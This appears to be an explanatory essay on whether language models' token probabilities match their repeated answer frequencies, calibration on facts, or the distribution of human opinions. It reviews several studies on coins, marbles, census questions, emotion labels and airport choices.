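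Some systems may produce several attempts internally and return only the answer that wins a vote. Repeated queries then measure how often each answer wins. If each attempt gives A with a probability of 0.699 and otherwise B, a majority vote of five attempts returns A about 84% of the time. The logprobs from one attempt would be a poor estimate of this figure, and so would their average over many attempts, which estimates 0.699. Unless the provider reveals how many attempts the system makes and how it chooses between them, the evaluator has to estimate the whole system's answer frequencies by counting its final answers.

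## Does the frequency show what is true or what people think?

Suppose a model answers "yes" in 80 of 100 queries that ask whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The count is a good estimate of how often the model gives that answer. It doesn't mean that Sydney has an 80% chance of being the capital, which is Canberra, or that 80% of people would say Sydney. A figure of 80% could belong to any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

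| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model answers A in 80% of queries | Send the same question many times |
| Answers that the model gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time | Check many such answers against the correct ones |
| 80% of people would answer A | Survey people |

A model is calibrated on a set of questions, not on a single one, if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. If it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 on each of 1,000 questions, and 800 of those answers are right, it is calibrated on that set. If it gives the same probability on 1,000 trick questions and only 300 answers are right, it is badly calibrated on the new set, but it still gives its preferred answer in 80% of replies.

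If a perfectly calibrated model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8, fewer than 80% of its replies may be right. Suppose each question has two options, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, a reply is right if the model draws the preferred option and that option is correct (0.8 × 0.8), or if it draws the other option and that one is correct (0.2 × 0.2), so 68% of replies are right. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its preferred option and is right 80% of the time.

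### What the citation supports

Thelwall and Yang claim that token probabilities approximate how often each token would be the answer to a repeated query. They cite *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), by Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, who write in the introduction that in question answering, a pre-trained model's token probabilities "tend to match the rates at which the corresponding tokens actually occur".

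The sentence opens by calling language models "remarkably well-calibrated", which in question answering means that their probabilities match how often the answers are correct. Out of context, the rest of the sentence could refer to tokens in the model's own repeated replies, but a match with those replies would not be remarkable, because the program draws them from the same probabilities. The citation therefore supports a claim about correct answers, so Thelwall and Yang's claim about repeated queries needs the sampling argument instead.

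Ahdritz and colleagues treat calibration as background and credit the finding to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). Their sentence is also limited to pre-trained models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text. That limit matters, because pre-training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a certain passage continues with A 80% of the time and with B otherwise, and the model gives A a probability of $q$. Training minimises the average negative logprob of the token that came next:

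$$L(q) = -0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $q$ is 0.8. A model that matches the text will often be calibrated on questions of fact too if the text is usually accurate, but it can match the text closely and still be wrong if the text often repeats a misconception.

Companies train chat models further, partly by rewarding good replies. Suppose A is right 80% of the time, the only other answer is right the other 20%, and each right reply earns one point. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its average reward is $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$, which is highest when $q$ is 1. Real training is more complicated, but this example shows how a reward for right answers can make a model answer A every time.

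*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* compared eight open-weight models before and after this later training. One task was to name the colour of a marble drawn from a bag of two colours. The pre-trained versions gave the two colours a total probability of 30% to 54%, and the chat versions gave them 54% to 100%, so later training made a usable answer more likely. But it concentrated the probability on one colour, even though the chat versions' prompt included an instruction to match the numbers in the question. Entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome, fell by 0.5 bits on average.

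Studies disagree about whether chat models are calibrated on factual questions. According to the same paper, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported good calibration for GPT models, while Phan and colleagues (2025) reported poor calibration. Phan and colleagues chose questions that leading models failed to answer, which makes overconfidence more likely. Both findings could be right for the questions each study used.

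Calibration also doesn't show why a model is uncertain, a question Ahdritz and colleagues studied. The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have essentially one correct continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several countries hasn't learned the answer. The words "Vänern is" have many good continuations, so even a model with complete information would be uncertain. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.3 in both cases, the model will draw it about 30% of the time in each.

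To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Ahdritz and colleagues checked whether a much larger model was also uncertain at the same point in a text. If the larger model was confident, they took the smaller model's uncertainty as a sign of missing knowledge. Simple classifiers could often predict the larger model's confidence from the smaller model's internal values, even among tokens where the smaller model was about equally uncertain. The internal values therefore contain information about missing knowledge that token probabilities and a count of replies would not show.

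### Coins, dice and marbles

Games of chance are a convenient test because the correct odds are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, GPT-4.1 always answered "heads" for a fair coin, with an average token probability of 0.999. When told to roll a fair die, it answered "4" in all five replies, with an average token probability of 0.92. In both cases the probabilities fit the model's replies but are far from the true odds of one half and one sixth.

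DeepSeek-Chat's results are harder to explain. It also answered "4" in all ten replies to the die prompts, but its average token probability was only 0.30 in the five replies to "Roll a six-sided die" and 0.59 in the five that specified a fair die. If the service had drawn each reply from the reported probabilities, the chance of five 4s in a row would have been at most 0.24% for the first prompt and 7% for the second. The service may have sampled from a different distribution than the one it reported, for example by using another temperature. Five replies per prompt are too few to test this, but the result suggests that a hosted service's reported probabilities can differ from its answer frequencies as well as from the true odds.

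The marble questions from the 2024 paper state the odds indirectly. In one, a boy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, although the chance of red is 50.3%. Over all the two-colour questions, its probability for each colour was wrong by about 28 percentage points on average. A fixed rule that gives 70% to the more numerous colour, whatever the numbers, would have been wrong by about 11 points. (These figures convert the paper's distance measure into percentage points.)

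Word order also affected the model's answers. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its probability to purple for all 100 combinations of numbers, including those with more white marbles. An evaluator who repeated one of these questions would learn that the model usually says purple, but nothing about the contents of the bag.

Answering "red" every time is right if the model should give its best guess, because always naming the more likely colour is correct more often than naming each colour in proportion to its probability. It is a mistake if the model should simulate the draw, as the paper assumes. That assumption is reasonable when the prompt is an incomplete story about a marble, but less so when the model is asked to predict the marble's colour.

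Models can also write out odds that their token probabilities do not match. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how biased a coin was and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The models came much closer to that bias when they wrote out the percentages, or a sequence of 30 flips in one reply.

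*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt includes how common burnout, anxiety and depression are among hospital staff who work in surgical wards and among those who don't, and states that 18% work in surgical wards. In a multiple-choice question about the chance that a worker named Sam has anxiety, the model gives the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. In an open-ended reply about which condition Sam has, it starts by favouring anxiety, but then calculates a probability of 14.6% for burnout and 10.5% for anxiety, which contradicts its opening choice. The token probability at the start of that reply measures how likely the model is to write a given answer, not the odds in the data, which it calculates later.

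*D-Models and E-Models* (2026) tests a harder request, in which the model must produce a long list of numbers in stated proportions. In one task, the proportions were 10% for 1, 70% for 2, and 10% each for 3 and 4. The paper divides eight models into two groups. In the group that includes Mistral-Small, the probabilities at each step were fairly close to the requested proportions. In the group that includes Qwen-2.5, one number had a probability close to 1 at each step, but that number changed from step to step.

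Neither group produced the requested proportions accurately. To match them, an average of about 23% of the numbers in the Qwen-2.5 group's lists would have had to change, and about 16% in the Mistral-Small group's. The token probabilities, averaged over all the steps, were much closer to the lists, differing by about 1% and 4%. This again shows that probabilities can match a model's output while both miss the target. But each number came after earlier ones in the same list, so these results don't show whether the probabilities would match the answers to separate queries. For a model like Qwen-2.5, the probability at a single step would also be a very poor estimate of a number's share of the list.

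### Do simulated respondents answer as people do?

For opinions, researchers compare the model's probability for each answer with the share of people who hold that view. Nguyen and colleagues interpret a 90% probability of "yes" as agreement from 90% of simulated respondents. If the draws are independent, the share of simulated respondents who agree approaches the token probability as the number of draws grows. To draw conclusions about real people, they must also assume that the model's probability is to some extent calibrated to the share of people who would endorse the statement. They acknowledge that this assumption has no theoretical justification and rests on empirical results.

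The assumption is somewhat plausible because views that many people express tend to appear often in the pre-training text. But people seldom write down what everyone already knows, and those who write most online are not a random sample of the public. Later training can also concentrate the probabilities on fewer answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that many models gave answers probabilities close to 0 or 1, while people were much more divided.

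The test used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, with about 23 people rating each statement. The raters said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 86% of raters agreed and 95% expected most others to agree. GPT-3.5's probabilities implied that 95% would agree, which is fairly close, but that only 40% would expect others to agree, which is far too low.

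Nguyen and colleagues combined the two questions into one score for how far a statement is common sense. The first part is twice agreement's distance from an even split, so 86% agreement gives 73%. The second part is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority view, which was 95% for the human raters. The score is the square root of their product, which is 83% for the human raters and 60% for GPT-3.5.

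Across all the statements, the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, compared with only 0.13 for GPT-4o's. When Nguyen and colleagues split the human raters into random halves, the two halves' scores had a correlation of 0.60, which is low partly because each half had only 11 or 12 raters per statement. By the usual formulas for measurement error, a model that gave the true scores would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the full human sample, so the models had more room for improvement than the gap between 0.43 and 0.60.

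The score also doesn't show which way opinion leans. If 86% of people and 14% of simulated respondents agree with a statement, both groups are equally far from an even split, and they can get the same score if they are equally good at predicting their own group's majority. A high correlation would therefore not prove that the model's probability of "yes" matches the share of people who say yes.

Census questions allow a more direct comparison because the population's answers are well known. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which has data on about 3.2 million people. The population divides almost evenly on some questions, such as sex, and unevenly on others, such as whether the person has given birth in the past year. The models' probabilities hardly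 reflected these differences and depended heavily on the order and labels of the options.

When the researchers averaged over different orders of the answer options, the models' answers were on average no closer to the census than to an even split between the options. This could make a model appear to represent one group better than another because that group's answers were more evenly divided. However, models with more than 70 billion parameters tended to agree more closely with the census after instruction training.

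An average over several versions of a prompt can be wrong for every one of them, which matters to anyone who wants to predict replies. A model that always picks the option labelled A would average 50% "yes" across the two orders of the options, but it would answer "yes" every time with one order and never with the other.

Newer models also differ from people when evaluators count replies instead of reading token probabilities. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which emotion each of 2,000 Reddit comments expressed. They collected 40 replies per comment, ten at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, and compared the share of replies naming each emotion with the labels that three to five people had chosen.

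The difference between a model's distribution and the human raters' distribution ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The averages were 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A small model trained on human labels for such comments scored 0.30. Some of the difference must come from chance, since three people can only produce shares in thirds. But the four models scored between 0.31 and 0.56 on comments where all the human raters chose the same emotion. Three of the four, including both commercial models, chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points too often and "neutral" 12 to 14 points too rarely.

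Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes sampling more random, reduced GPT-5.4-mini's difference only from 0.575 to 0.554. Inoshita and colleagues point out that variation from sampling differs from disagreement between people. People may disagree about a sarcastic comment because they have different backgrounds or read it differently, whereas a model's replies vary because the program draws tokens at random. The counts can accurately show how often the model gives each answer without showing how many people would see annoyance in the comment.

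### Asking the model to predict the public

An evaluator who wants to know what people think can, for example, describe a group in the prompt and ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. The percentages the model writes out, called a verbalised distribution, often predict survey results better than the model's own answers do.

Meister and colleagues compared verbalised distributions with other methods in 2024, using two opinion datasets and a new survey about which books people would like to read. The prompts described a demographic group, and some also gave its real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the average share of answers that would have to change for the result to match the human distribution:

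| Method | Share that would have to change |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, verbalised distribution | 23% |
| GPT-4, token probabilities flattened with a temperature | 27% |
| GPT-4, list of 30 answers in one reply | 28% |
| Equal shares for all options | 36% |
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 55% |

The token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share because they were concentrated on one or two options. Flattening them halved the error, which suggests that they contained information about which answers were more common. But the flattened probabilities no longer predict GPT-4's replies at its ordinary temperature.

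Meister and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are misleading and underestimate what models can do. This conclusion is right if the aim is to find out what information a model has about a group's opinions. But a researcher may instead want to predict the results of a simulation in which the model answers as one group member at a time. Concentrated token probabilities may then correctly indicate that nearly all the simulated people will agree.

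In Gong and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini answered each question 20 times as a member of each demographic group, and in many cases all 20 answers were the same. The model also wrote out the group's percentages once. These percentages were closer than the 20 answers to the results of a large American opinion survey in 1,299 of 1,680 cases (77%). The individual answers could match the survey better when nearly everyone in the real group held the same opinion.

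The written percentages also took one query instead of 20, and their errors were easier to predict. A statistical model given only the question, the group and the prompt's wording explained about half of the variation in error on new questions. The same approach could not predict the errors in the repeated individual answers.

This method plausibly works better because a model can write "60% and 40%" even if its training has made it choose the same option every time, and because its training text may include polls that give such percentages. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may have seen summaries of the survey they used, which came out before the model's training data ended. If so, it may do better on that survey than on a new one.

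There are also reasons to be cautious about using a model's written percentages to predict people's answers. Meister and colleagues asked people to guess other groups' answers on the two American datasets. In people's estimates, 25% of the answers would have had to change to match the real ones, compared with 20% in GPT-4's. The researchers do not find GPT-4's smaller error reassuring, because people are known to be poor judges of their political opponents' opinions. Gong and colleagues found larger errors for conservative groups.

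Different models can also write very different percentages. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 American airports as a destination. Two Llama models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, agreed on the most likely destination for only 6 of the 20 traveller profiles. Where they disagreed, at least one must have been wrong about real travellers, but the study had no data on actual travel choices to show which.

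A pilot test in the same study is the clearest evidence that written percentages do not measure how often a model gives each answer. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name a single destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At a temperature of 1, it named Chicago O'Hare in 97% of replies and Chicago Midway in the rest. At 0.2, it named O'Hare every time.

When asked for percentages instead, the model named 34 or 35 airports in all across about 20 replies at each temperature. At a temperature of 1, it gave the five most likely airports a combined average of 46%, so O'Hare's written percentage must have been at least 51 points lower than the rate at which the model chose it. At a temperature of 0.2, the top five's share rose to only 58%.

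Huang and colleagues see this as a failure of repeated single choices, which missed nearly all the variety in the written percentages, and for their purpose it was. But an evaluator who wants to know how often the model recommends O'Hare should use the 97%. The two prompts are different requests, as they were when ChatGPT wrote out percentages for journal articles. An evaluator could instead ask a model to predict its own replies, but would have to check that prediction against repeated queries too.

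For simulations, Meister and colleagues suggest having the model write a percentage for each answer and using a separate program to draw answers at those rates. If the model writes 20% for O'Hare, the program will choose it in about 20% of draws, which may be closer to what real travellers do. A user who asks the same model to name one destination from Indianapolis will still get O'Hare almost every time.
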